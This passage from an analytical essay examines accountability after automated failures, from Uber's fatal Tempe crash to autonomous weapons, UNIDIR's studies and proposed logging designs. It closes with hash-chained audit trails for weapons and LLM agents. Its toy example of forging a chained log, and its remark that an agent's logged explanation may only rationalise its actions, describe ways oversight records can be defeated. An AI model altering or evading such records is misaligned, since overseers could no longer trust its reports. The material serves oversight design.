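Investigators needed company documents and interviews to learn why Uber had chosen these settings. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. Both companies said that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both problems after the crash, though this does not show how seriously anyone had weighed the danger beforehand.

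The same kinds of evidence showed what Uber knew. The company had used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for people crossing mid-block, and operators said they routinely met such people on the road. Yet the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing mid-block, even though the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the others. However, supervisors rarely watched footage from the operator-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

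### The company and the safety driver

The inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but its records showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

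The camera did not show what the backup driver was looking at. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while a show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but both accounts agree that she was not watching the road.

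Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this spared the company a civil case that might have set a precedent on liability. Maricopa County prosecutors had a conflict of interest because they had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the criminal file to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons and did not discuss individual managers or engineers. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety practices. She also doubted that the collision video showed events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the driver should have seen.

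The case then returned to Maricopa County. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a felony, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

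### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a name for what may have happened to Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term applies when the person blamed had only limited control over what the system did.

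Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a failure worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which they needed to know. Early news coverage blamed human error. She argues that coverage of the Tempe crash similarly turned to the driver soon after the release of the video.

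Much of the NTSB's analysis supports Vasquez. The agency describes people as very poor at monitoring automation, and more likely to stop paying attention when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and the car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. Even so, the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A critic writing on the website Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's analysis and leaves the driving system's faults out of the contributing factors. The second complaint is partly fair, because the agency faulted Uber for failing to manage the software's limitations only in a separate finding.

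The prosecution argued that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. She had the training, a steering wheel, a brake pedal and an unobstructed view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reported that she had less than a second to react, which was the time left after she looked up. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. It is hard to attribute a lapse that long to software, even if the software encouraged it.

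Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, and that not every automated system produces a crumple zone. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients' reports of pain. Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up, so her conviction seems defensible. But Uber's managers also had control over crew size, braking limits and supervision, and no court examined how they used it. Elish's concept fits that omission better than the conviction.

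### Applying the Tempe evidence to a weapon

Recognition software in a weapon also labels objects from sensor readings. With a log as full as Uber's, investigators could see whether a truck carrying pipes had matched the profile of a rocket launcher throughout the approach or only in the last half-second. They could not tell this from a log that kept only the final label. In Tempe, such a log would have shown "bicycle", an understandable mistake about a woman pushing one, and investigators might never have learned that the software had discarded its track of her at least half a dozen times.

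The crash damaged the Volvo's front end but left its records intact. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so investigators may have only what it transmitted beforehand. Uber gave its data to an outside agency, but an army can classify its logs and investigate itself, as the US military did after the Vincennes shootdown. Investigators probably could not return to a battlefield four nights later with the same weapon to test what its operator could have seen. They may also struggle to find the developer's files, because developers can change hands. Another company has acquired Uber's self-driving unit since the crash, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

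Evidence about the user would also differ. Vasquez had a task during the last six seconds, and a camera recorded whether she was doing it. The user of an autonomous weapon may have no task after launch, so investigators would depend mostly on evidence from before launch. Uber's training files and phone-violation records resemble that evidence more than the sensor log does.

Arizona could charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, but carelessness alone would not make a weapon's operator a war criminal. The operator could still take most of the public blame, and would struggle to show that the software's settings had caused the death if the army kept the log secret.

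## UNIDIR's proposals for understanding autonomous weapons after use

When an army releases its logs, investigators still have to decide what to look for in them. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has proposed one answer. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and dependent on voluntary funding, and has studied autonomy in weapons since 2013. Its reports give their authors' views and do not bind governments.

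The central study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), examines what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable, and how much of each quality a weapon needs. "Black box" here means a system whose workings its users cannot see, rather than a flight recorder. UNIDIR published the study in September 2020, while government experts were meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. A year later, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) brought together the institute's findings, including what people need to understand after an attack.

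### Predictability and understandability

Predictability is the degree to which someone can say what a system will do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, point out that this covers mistakes as well as correct results. If a tester can say in advance that a camera will confuse irrigation pipes with launch tubes, the camera is predictable in that respect. Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does.

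A system can be predictable without being understandable, or understandable without being predictable. Suppose recognition software correctly identifies parked rocket launchers in ten thousand daylight photographs. Its testers can predict what it will do with the next such photograph, but they may have no idea whether it responds to the tubes, the wheels or the shadow underneath. A landmine is easy to understand because pressure sets it off, but nobody can predict who will step on it.

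The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was closer to the landmine. Anyone with access could read its written criteria for recognising a missile, but the crew did not foresee that a Tornado coming in to land would meet those criteria.

If an opaque system passes every test, its users may not see the need for an explanation of how it works until it fails in a way the tests didn't reveal. An understandable system can also behave unexpectedly, but investigators then have a good chance of working out why.

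Spazian and colleagues write that neither quality is static or "universally measurable". Both depend on the person and the environment. In the truck case, the engineer who trained the recognition software may know that it relies on long parallel edges, while an operator with two days' training may know only that a red box on the screen means a launcher. Both could predict the munition's behaviour equally well on a desert test range, but over farmland in the irrigation season only the engineer would expect trouble. An investigator therefore learns very little from a manufacturer's statement that its system "is understandable" unless the manufacturer also specifies who could understand it and in what conditions.

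### Before, during and after use

Holland Michel distinguishes what people need from these qualities before, during and after a system's use. Before use, a legal reviewer has to know the weapon well enough to recommend limits, and a commander has to predict what it will do in a particular area at a particular time. During use, an operator with a working video link has to recognise that something is going wrong while there is still time to intervene.

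In a footnote to their findings on accountability, Spazian and colleagues write that people assessing an attack afterwards need to understand why the system behaved as it did and why certain effects resulted. They also need to consider whether those responsible for its use reasonably anticipated the effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm, and otherwise followed international humanitarian law and their rules of engagement.

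A log can help most in explaining why the system behaved as it did. In the truck case, it would show which software version was running and how strongly the truck matched the launcher profile. If the munition had learned its categories from examples, though, investigators would probably be unable to explain how it turned sensor data into labels, the same problem the National Transportation Safety Board had in Tempe.

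Why a strike had the effects it did is a separate question that is easy to overlook. The recognition software's match explains why the munition hit the truck, but not why four people died. Three farm workers were riding with the driver, perhaps because the farm had only one vehicle. The brigade may also have fitted a larger warhead than it needed. A person chose that warhead, and even a complete explanation of the software would not cover that choice.

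To judge what the users reasonably anticipated, investigators have to establish what was predictable at 14:02, when the operator launched the munition. Within a week of the strike, engineers might run the software on farm photographs and find that it confuses pipes with tubes. This would help establish the cause, but it would not show that the operator knew or could have known about the confusion. The clearer the engineers' explanation, the more obvious the danger will seem in hindsight. Investigators can guard against hindsight by relying on documents written before the launch, such as the manual, the test reports and the operator's training file.

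Spazian and colleagues also warn that if a weapon has to make many complex "decisions" to carry out a command, the person's order could be a less direct cause of the effects. Operators have a fair idea of what a munition might meet if they send it into a four-kilometre box for forty minutes, but not if they send it over a whole province for three days, although the order may be just as short.

### The five avenues for action

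*UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a short summary of Holland Michel's study, lists the study's five "avenues for action". They are to adopt a common taxonomy of predictability and understandability, explore non-military work on them, study what determines the appropriate level of each, develop standardised metrics, and assess whether training and testing regimes can produce robust understanding and allow for unpredictability.

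A common taxonomy would help investigators compare documents. An army might call a munition "predictable" because it flies where its operator sends it, while the manufacturer calls it predictable because its software gives consistent results in tests. Their documents would appear to agree, and an investigator could waste weeks on the misunderstanding.

Civilian work could supply methods. The Tempe investigation, for example, combined a detailed log with company files and a reconstruction at the scene. Holland Michel proposed exploring civilian initiatives but did not propose giving a civilian agency authority over military accidents.

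Research on appropriate levels would give investigators something to compare a commander's choice against. A munition that attacks warships in open sea may need less from its user than one that hunts vehicles near a market town. If an army had worked out the difference beforehand, an investigator could check whether the commander had respected it. A standard metric would also help investigators. If an official approved the munition for use over farmland after seeing a poor grade for that setting, the grade would be strong evidence of what the official knew.

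Training and testing would probably help an investigator most because they leave records. A good training file shows who learned what, on which software version and with which examples. Uber's training records helped to show that the company knew people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Even for training and testing regimes, Holland Michel proposed only to assess whether they are viable.

The five avenues do not include a recorder for weapons, a list of the data it should hold or a period for keeping them. They also do not include a body to investigate incidents or a duty on armies to release evidence. Spazian and colleagues' findings on responsibility and accountability omit these measures too. The omission is understandable because UNIDIR was writing for diplomats who had not yet agreed on what the basic words meant. However, its account of post-use assessment assumes that someone has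 both the evidence and the authority to use it. If the munition in the truck case had kept no log, or the army had refused to release it, the five avenues would not have given investigators another way to get the same information.

### The lack of an agreed measure

UNIDIR's approach is open to the objection that it rests on a quality nobody can measure. UNIDIR partly conceded this when it announced the study in *Mystery Machines* (2020), saying there was not enough clarity about how appropriate thresholds "could be measured and enforced". Governments do not use the vocabulary consistently either. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as parts of a concept that participants interpret differently. If an army must ensure "sufficient" understanding and there is no measure of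 it, the army can decide for itself that its operators understood enough.

The objection hardly applies to the first parts of a post-use assessment. Engineers don't need a scale of understandability to find out why the munition attacked the truck, much as Dahlgren's analysts established the Airbus's altitude without grading the Aegis system. An investigator also doesn't need to measure how well the operator understood a test report to learn whether the operator opened it.

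This point has more force when investigators ask what the operator should have anticipated. Courts often decide, without any numerical measure, what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But in a case about a driver, they can draw on traffic rules, the driving test and their own experience of roads. They have nothing comparable for the operator of a loitering munition, so they would depend heavily on the army's own view of what its operators needed to know.

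Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the campaign group Article 36, argue that a weapon's user must understand it, and discuss how sufficient understanding could be assessed. An army could, for instance, show an operator fifty recorded scenes from the area where the munition will fly and ask for each whether the munition would attack. Comparing the answers with the software's output would measure how well that operator could predict the munition's behaviour in that area, which would be useful even if the result did not apply to other operators or places.

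Investigators would need the individual answers as well as the score, because an operator who got 48 of the 50 scenes right would score 96% even if both mistakes involved trucks with long loads. The result would also go out of date with the next software update. An army could certify people who were not ready, as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes.

### Failures that nobody could specifically foresee

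Even a well-trained operator cannot anticipate some failures. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) explains that the data autonomous systems collect as they operate may be incomplete, of low quality or false, because an enemy can feed a sensor misleading signals. The data may also differ from those the developers used. War produces far more variety than any test programme, so Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can specifically predict. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), he called their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

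Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives examples of possible sensor errors. A camera trained in desert glare might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning, and an infrared sensor might take a cluster of radiators for a group of people. Soldiers could watch for the radiator mistake if testers had seen it, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

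Spazian and colleagues describe a resulting paradox about fault. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical problem that they could not have specifically anticipated. Yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. Holland Michel, speaking to Popular Science about unknown failure points, asked, "how do you enshrine that accountability?"

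Suppose testers estimate that the munition hits a wrong object once in every 200 launches. An operator who launches it once takes a 0.5% risk of a wrong strike. An official who approves 1,000 launches should expect about five wrong strikes, with less than a 1% chance of none. The official can therefore be almost certain of an error that each operator had good reason to think unlikely. On these figures, knowing that the weapon sometimes fails is stronger evidence that the official foresaw a wrong strike than that the operator did.

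However, the same reasoning would apply to artillery. Every army knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, but that does not make buying the guns a crime. A prosecutor would probably still have to connect an official's knowledge to a particular attack. An important difference is that gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, so they can keep their fire away from a village. With the failures Holland Michel describes, nobody knows which objects the system will mistake or under what conditions. The figure of one in 200 is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, and he argues that tests cannot reproduce the variety of war.

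An investigator should therefore be slow to accept that a failure was unforeseeable. The radiator failure might have been, but the pipe truck failure probably was not, because anyone testing a launcher detector for use over farmland could have thought of trucks with long loads. Investigators need the test plan as well as the test results, since only the plan shows what the testers considered and left out.

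They also need reports of earlier incidents, because a failure is no longer unknown once somebody has reported it. How much warning an earlier incident gives depends on how broadly an investigator describes it. Eleven days after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another shot down an American F/A-18. If an investigator describes the first incident as Patriot mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile, the second was foreseeable. But the system had misclassified the two aircraft as different kinds of missile, so a lawyer defending the Army could argue that the second error was new. A court can't tell from UNIDIR's paradox which description to use. The broader one seems fairer for judging officials who could have changed the system or its rules for the whole theatre, and the narrower one for judging a crew with a minute to decide.

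### Accidents and scapegoats

UNIDIR had raised similar concerns before Holland Michel joined the discussion. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody intended to harm, or harms people at an unintended time or place. Weapons are meant to cause harm, so an investigator needs to know what the users intended before treating a death as evidence that something went wrong.

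Much of the 2016 paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that what happens in one part directly affects the next, with no slack between them. Other researchers believe good organisation can prevent such accidents, citing aircraft carriers and air traffic control. UNIDIR doubted that their methods would work for weapons operating largely outside human supervision.

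If Perrow is right, investigators may not find one broken part or one careless person that caused an accident. A dusty lens, a slightly lower attack threshold and an unusual load might be fatal only in combination. If an inquiry insists on a single cause, the operator is the easiest to blame. UNIDIR warned that operators and designers could become "designated scapegoats" for systems that they could not reasonably understand or control, which resembles Elish's account of the human operator as a crumple zone. UNIDIR's paper also raises the question of who would be accountable for permitting unpredictable weapons, but does not answer it.

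Spazian and colleagues note that requiring users to understand autonomous weapons and anticipate their behavior may place a heavier burden of responsibility on them than conventional weapons do. A strict requirement could protect civilians by keeping an opaque weapon off the battlefield. But if an army uses the weapon anyway and has its operators sign a form saying they understand it, the requirement would mainly make the operators easier to blame.

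UNIDIR's 2016 paper describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how a system works better than they do. An operator's signed statement that they understood a weapon is therefore weak evidence that they did, even if it is sincere. Investigators can suffer from the illusion too. If a weapon strikes a truck carrying pipes, they may conclude that the software mistook the pipes for launch tubes, when it may have reacted to the truck's cab. Engineers could test this by editing the pipes out of the image and running the software again.

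The paper also describes a conflict between safety and secrecy. A commander might prefer to keep an attack secret through radio silence rather than let an operator monitor the weapon and shut it down. Radio silence would also remove most of the record if the munition destroys itself on impact. Investigators should then ask who ordered the silence and whether the mission needed it.

### What the operator could see

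Where a user does keep contact with the weapon, they see it only through the interface. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), another UNIDIR study, examines the screens, buttons and software through which operators monitor or override a system. Puscas argues that an interface gives people control only if it is usable and they are trained to use it. More autonomy makes both usability and adequate training harder to achieve.

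One response is to show the operator more of the machine's reasoning, for example on a dashboard that displays part of the AI's process or its conclusions. Puscas supports such efforts but warns that the added complexity can compromise human control. An operator with twenty seconds to stop an attack may do worse with three extra panels to read.

A dashboard would also help investigators if the console recorded what it displayed. They could see, for example, that a low-confidence warning was on the screen for eleven seconds and the operator did nothing. That would be better evidence of what the operator knew than the British board had for the Patriot crew. It would not prove that the operator read the warning, or that the warning accurately reflected the software's calculation.

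Puscas also thinks operators will need additional kinds of training for systems that keep learning after armies put them into service. An operator might train in March on a system that behaves differently by June. Investigators would need a copy of the software as it was at the time of the strike, to compare with the version the operator had learned to use. An army that stored only the latest version would unintentionally lose this evidence.

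### Scenarios and incident response

The basic problem remains, and UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the "black box" nature of AI among the technological challenges for armed forces. Meanwhile, the institute has turned to concrete cases. Its consultations in 2024 and 2025 suggested that states might not be ready to agree on a single interpretation of how the law applies to autonomous weapons, but were interested in practical measures to comply with it.

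UNIDIR's main result is a collection of exercises, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It describes situations on land, at sea and in the air in which armed forces might use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The compendium has 43 scenarios, each with a list of legal questions, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). UNIDIR scheduled four workshops on the scenarios during the government talks in Geneva, from 31 August to 3 September 2026.

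UNIDIR says the compendium "does not provide answers", so an investigator cannot cite it as a standard that a commander broke. Its value as evidence would depend on how armies use it. Suppose a state's military lawyers worked through a scenario with farm traffic near a suspected launcher and wrote that nobody should use a large search area there. If the brigade commander had attended, the notes would help show what the commander had reason to foresee. An army might therefore choose to keep no notes. UNIDIR also designed the scenarios to let states compare their views without disclosing sensitive information, which helps diplomacy but does little for an outside inquiry.

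UNIDIR's recent work also covers what happens after an incident. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on five regional consultations held in 2025. Participants worked through a fictional scenario that followed military AI from design and purchase to use and after-action review, in which a force examines its own conduct of an operation. Afina concludes that design choices, user interfaces, procurement guidelines and documentation all shape accountability in practice. This is closer to what an investigator needs than the five avenues were, because Afina recognises that people create or fail to create the evidence long before an attack.

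The report treats incident response alongside crisis management and risk reduction, and these aims can conflict. After a strike near a border, a government trying to prevent escalation may want to announce within hours that a malfunction was to blame. An investigator would want no such announcement until engineers had copied the software and secured the console. Once the government has blamed a malfunction, its own officers may find it awkward to report that the commander chose the wrong target profile.

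Some of the most important documents belong to companies. In February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework of responsible behaviour for firms that supply military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR noted that firms' decisions about design, data, testing and support directly affect accountability. But the framework is voluntary, so an investigator could not use it to make a manufacturer hand over its test plan.

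## Proposed records of who authorised an attack

UNIDIR's studies do not settle what an autonomous weapon should record, but other researchers have proposed designs. One requires soldiers to accept responsibility on screen before a mission, and another seals evidence that a person ordered each shot. A third works like an aircraft's flight recorder, and a fourth compares a drone's flight with limits that people set beforehand.

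### Accepting responsibility before launch

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator must work through before launching an armed robot. They built a partial prototype. Their robot follows written rules that people derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some rules forbid certain attacks, such as those near cultural property, and others oblige the robot to fire.

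The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain language, followed by related cases from the news, and the operator accepts the obligations one at a time. The program then displays any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

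*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) requires each rule to include its logical form, a description for the advisor to display and a flag showing whether the rule is active. If an army kept these data, an investigator could see which rules applied to a mission and what wording the operator had seen.

An operator who wants to fire when the rules forbid it needs a second person's code, ideally that of an immediate superior. The program lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator must tick each one. It also notifies military lawyers and international authorities of the override. One person can stop the robot without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the power to override a prohibition.

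In the truck case, the advisor's records would show that the operator had accepted an obligation to attack vehicles matching the launcher profile, and whether the screen had carried a warning about pipes. But a typed name does not prove that anyone read the screen. Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype by having an experimenter play an untrained user in two scenarios, one based on a 2006 case in which Taliban fighters had gathered at a cemetery. The program displayed the right rules, but the test did not measure what a real user would understand or do differently.

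The design also depends on rules that people can read, and the proposal did not advocate neural-network learning for any of the ethical components. The advisor could record which class of target an operator accepted, but not how a learning system came to place a farm truck in that class. The proposal also called for the people who write the rules and translate them into code to accept responsibility, and records of this could lead an investigator beyond the operator to them.

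### Sealed evidence of each shot

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes checking after a suspicious attack whether a person ordered it. The aim is to make a ban on autonomous weapons enforceable. A remotely operated weapon may need only a software change to start choosing its own targets, and inspectors can hardly prove that its code contains no such option. The proposal requires evidence that a person chose each target, because an operator can accept responsibility for a whole mission without choosing any particular one.

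The operator's console would record what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and each command. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the commander, perhaps from physical keys that each had to guard personally. The state would keep these records. A device on the console would calculate a digest, a short code that depends on every bit of the record, and store it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection.

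Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect the digests, which reveal nothing about the attack. If they later suspected a weapon of acting alone, they could ask the state for the record. They could detect any alteration because the altered record would no longer match the digest. Gubrud (2014) adds in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a quota of random checks could supplement inquiries into suspicious attacks.

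A second glass box, on the weapon, would record the time of firing. It would receive the console's digest over the radio link immediately after the shot. If the command came before the shot and the weapon held the matching digest, inspectors would have good evidence that this console was in contact with this weapon at the time.

For the truck strike, the console would hold a launch command at 14:02 and no entry at 14:25, which would suggest that no person had chosen the truck. But the second glass box would have exploded before it could receive anything, so the scheme works better for an armed drone that returns to base than for a munition that dives into its target.

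Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. A colleague could borrow a key, for example, and the video they describe covers the operator's hands but not necessarily the face.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what the recorder should hold for a robot that works among people, including camera images, sound, motor commands, joint positions, the state of the network connection and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI.

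*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder could not affect the robot's behaviour. Every recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the fields for the operator, the robot's decisions and the reasons for those decisions are optional.

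By default, the draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. A forty-minute flight would produce 1,200 movement records and 240 images. These rates are enough for a robot that fetches drinks, but in Tempe, Uber's software changed its label for Elaine Herzberg several times in 1.1 seconds, and a recorder using the draft's defaults could have missed every change.

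### Testing limits without opening the drone

An army may be unable to examine the software of a drone it has bought. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) therefore treat the drone as a black box, assume that nobody can contact it in flight, and check only what people can observe before and afterwards. Their procedure is called the Glass Box, but it is unrelated to Gubrud and Altmann's device of the same name.

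Before a flight, the people involved turn a general value into a rule, and the rule into a testable requirement. "Obey the law" might become "obey the flight rules", then "stay below this height and away from that airport". After the flight, someone checks whether each requirement was met, for example by comparing the drone's route with the plan. Some requirements apply to people, so a missing authorisation or a skipped safety check would count as a violation.

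Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies the method to an imaginary armed drone that protects soldiers clearing bombs from a road. Its software must be at least 99% confident before it attacks. The drone kills three people behind a rock, having identified two as enemy fighters with 100% confidence and one with 97%. Outside auditors find that the software averaged the three scores, which gave 99%. They can find this mistake without explaining the face recognition, and it leads back to whoever wrote or approved the requirement, which did not specify whether the 99% applied to each person.

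The method can only detect breaches of requirements that someone thought to write. The munition in the truck case killed four people, but it could still meet every requirement on such a list because it stayed inside its search box, kept to its time limit and attacked an object that its software scored as a launcher.

| Design | Evidence about the truck strike | What investigators would still lack |
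|---|---|---|
| Responsibility advisor | The operator's training date, the rules they accepted and their typed name | The munition's flight and sensor readings |
| Sealed engagement record | The operator's screen and hands, the launch command, two identity codes | The munition's own data from its last minutes |
| Ethical black box | Sensor readings, movements and perhaps decisions, if the box survived | The commander's approval |
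| Glass Box procedure | The requirements and authorisations, and the test results | The reason the truck matched the profile |

Investigators would want all of this in one sequence that combines entries from several people and machines. They would also need to know that nobody had changed the entries after they were recorded.

### How a chained log exposes an altered entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length. The same data always give the same digest, and even a tiny change gives a different one. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from a digest to the data, or to find a second set of data with the same digest. SHA-256, a widely used function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, or about 10⁷⁷.

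In a chained log, the computer calculates each digest from the new entry and the previous digest together:

digest of entry *n* = H(digest of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Real digests take too long to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. The running total starts at the previous digest, or 0 for the first entry. For each of the entry's five numbers in turn, the function multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

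| Entry | Time | Operator | Software version | Digest of sensor data | Command | Digest of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1355 | 7 | 42 | 618 | 1 (approve search) | 228 |
| 2 | 1401 | 17 | 42 | 264 | 2 (load launcher profile) | 514 |
| 3 | 1402 | 17 | 42 | 903 | 3 (launch) | 594 |

Operator 7 is the commander, and the sensor data are the images on the user's screen. For the first entry, 1355 divided by 997 leaves a remainder of 358. Next, 358 × 31 + 7 is 11,105, which leaves a remainder of 138. The other three numbers give remainders of 332, 940 and finally 228.

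Suppose someone wants to blame a different soldier for loading the profile, and changes operator 17 to 23 in the second entry. An auditor who recalculates that entry's digest gets 797, but the log contains 514. The forger could replace 514 with 797, but the third entry would then give 614 instead of 594. Replacing that too would make the whole log consistent again. An auditor would then detect the change only if someone outside the forger's control had already received the number 594. The army therefore has to send the latest digest quickly to an outsider, a role that inspectors fill in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme.

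The toy function also has a weakness that a cryptographic one is designed to avoid. If the forger changes the operator to 23 and the sensor digest from 264 to 480, the second entry gives 514 again and every later entry still matches. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard specifies a non-cryptographic hash for its checksums, which can detect a failing memory chip but which a competent forger could get round. Anyone able to alter a record could also recalculate its checksum, because the draft does not chain the records or store a copy elsewhere.

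### What a valid chain can still conceal

A chain protects an entry only after the computer has written it. If operator 23 had borrowed operator 17's login, the log would have named the wrong person, and every digest would still be correct. A clock running four minutes slow would also put wrong times in the log without making any digest incorrect. A target database can likewise pass a digest check while its contents are wrong, which matters for the databases behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

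Some events never enter the log. Suppose a liaison officer telephoned the brigade at 13:50 to warn that farmers were moving pipes. If nobody typed in the warning, the chain would still be valid. Winfield and colleagues give a similar example in a 2020 paper, in which an imaginary care robot fails to raise the alarm when an elderly woman falls. Its recorder has no entry for the fall because disinfectant has damaged the robot's sensors and the robot's link to the home's other sensors keeps failing. The investigators work out what happened with help from a neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner who wiped down the robot.

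Deleting the end of a log is also easy. If someone removes the launch entry, the first two entries still pass verification. Only a person who has the number 594 would know that a third entry had existed.

A thoughtless approval is harder to find because nothing in the entry is false. The approval gives the digest 228 whether the commander studied the road for twenty minutes or approved the search without looking. If the console also recorded when the image opened, investigators might learn that the approval came two seconds later. They could not conclude much from a long delay, since the commander might have been doing something else. A pattern over many attacks might be a better clue. A commander who approved 400 proposals in a month and refused none would have to explain how they had checked them.

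### Audit trails for AI agents

Civilian developers face similar problems with large language models and with agents, which often use these models to plan and act over many steps. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which settings were active, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. Such information is often scattered across test records, configuration files and emails.

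Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It would hold approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events such as training runs and updates. Each system would send short messages to a store that accepts new entries but does not let users edit old ones. An auditor could search the store and verify its contents. Ojewale and colleagues also released a Python library that developers can add to their existing tools.

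For a weapon, the most useful part of an audit trail is the waiver. If the update a week before the truck strike lowered the score required for an attack, a technical log would show the old and new scores. An audit trail could also include a waiver showing that an official had approved the update before anyone retested it on farm vehicles, on condition that nobody used it over farmland. Investigators could then ask whether anyone had told the brigade about that condition.

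Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey agents in four fields, including vehicles, robots and drones. They argue that an auditable agent needs traceable use of its tools, logs that reveal tampering, numbered versions of its policies, a record of changes to its memory, a way for people to override it, and clear boundaries of responsibility. In all four fields, they find inadequate human oversight and little integration of monitoring during operation. They also warn that an agent's explanation may merely rationalise what it did. A logged explanation is therefore much weaker evidence of why the agent acted than of what it wrote.

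The software for such trails exists, and the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk civilian systems. However, Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with invented cases, so their paper does not show how reliable a trail is when an organisation has something to hide. Software also cannot make an official record the real reason for a waiver.

### The fields a weapon's record would need

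Drawing on these designs, a log for the munition in the truck case would need at least the following fields.

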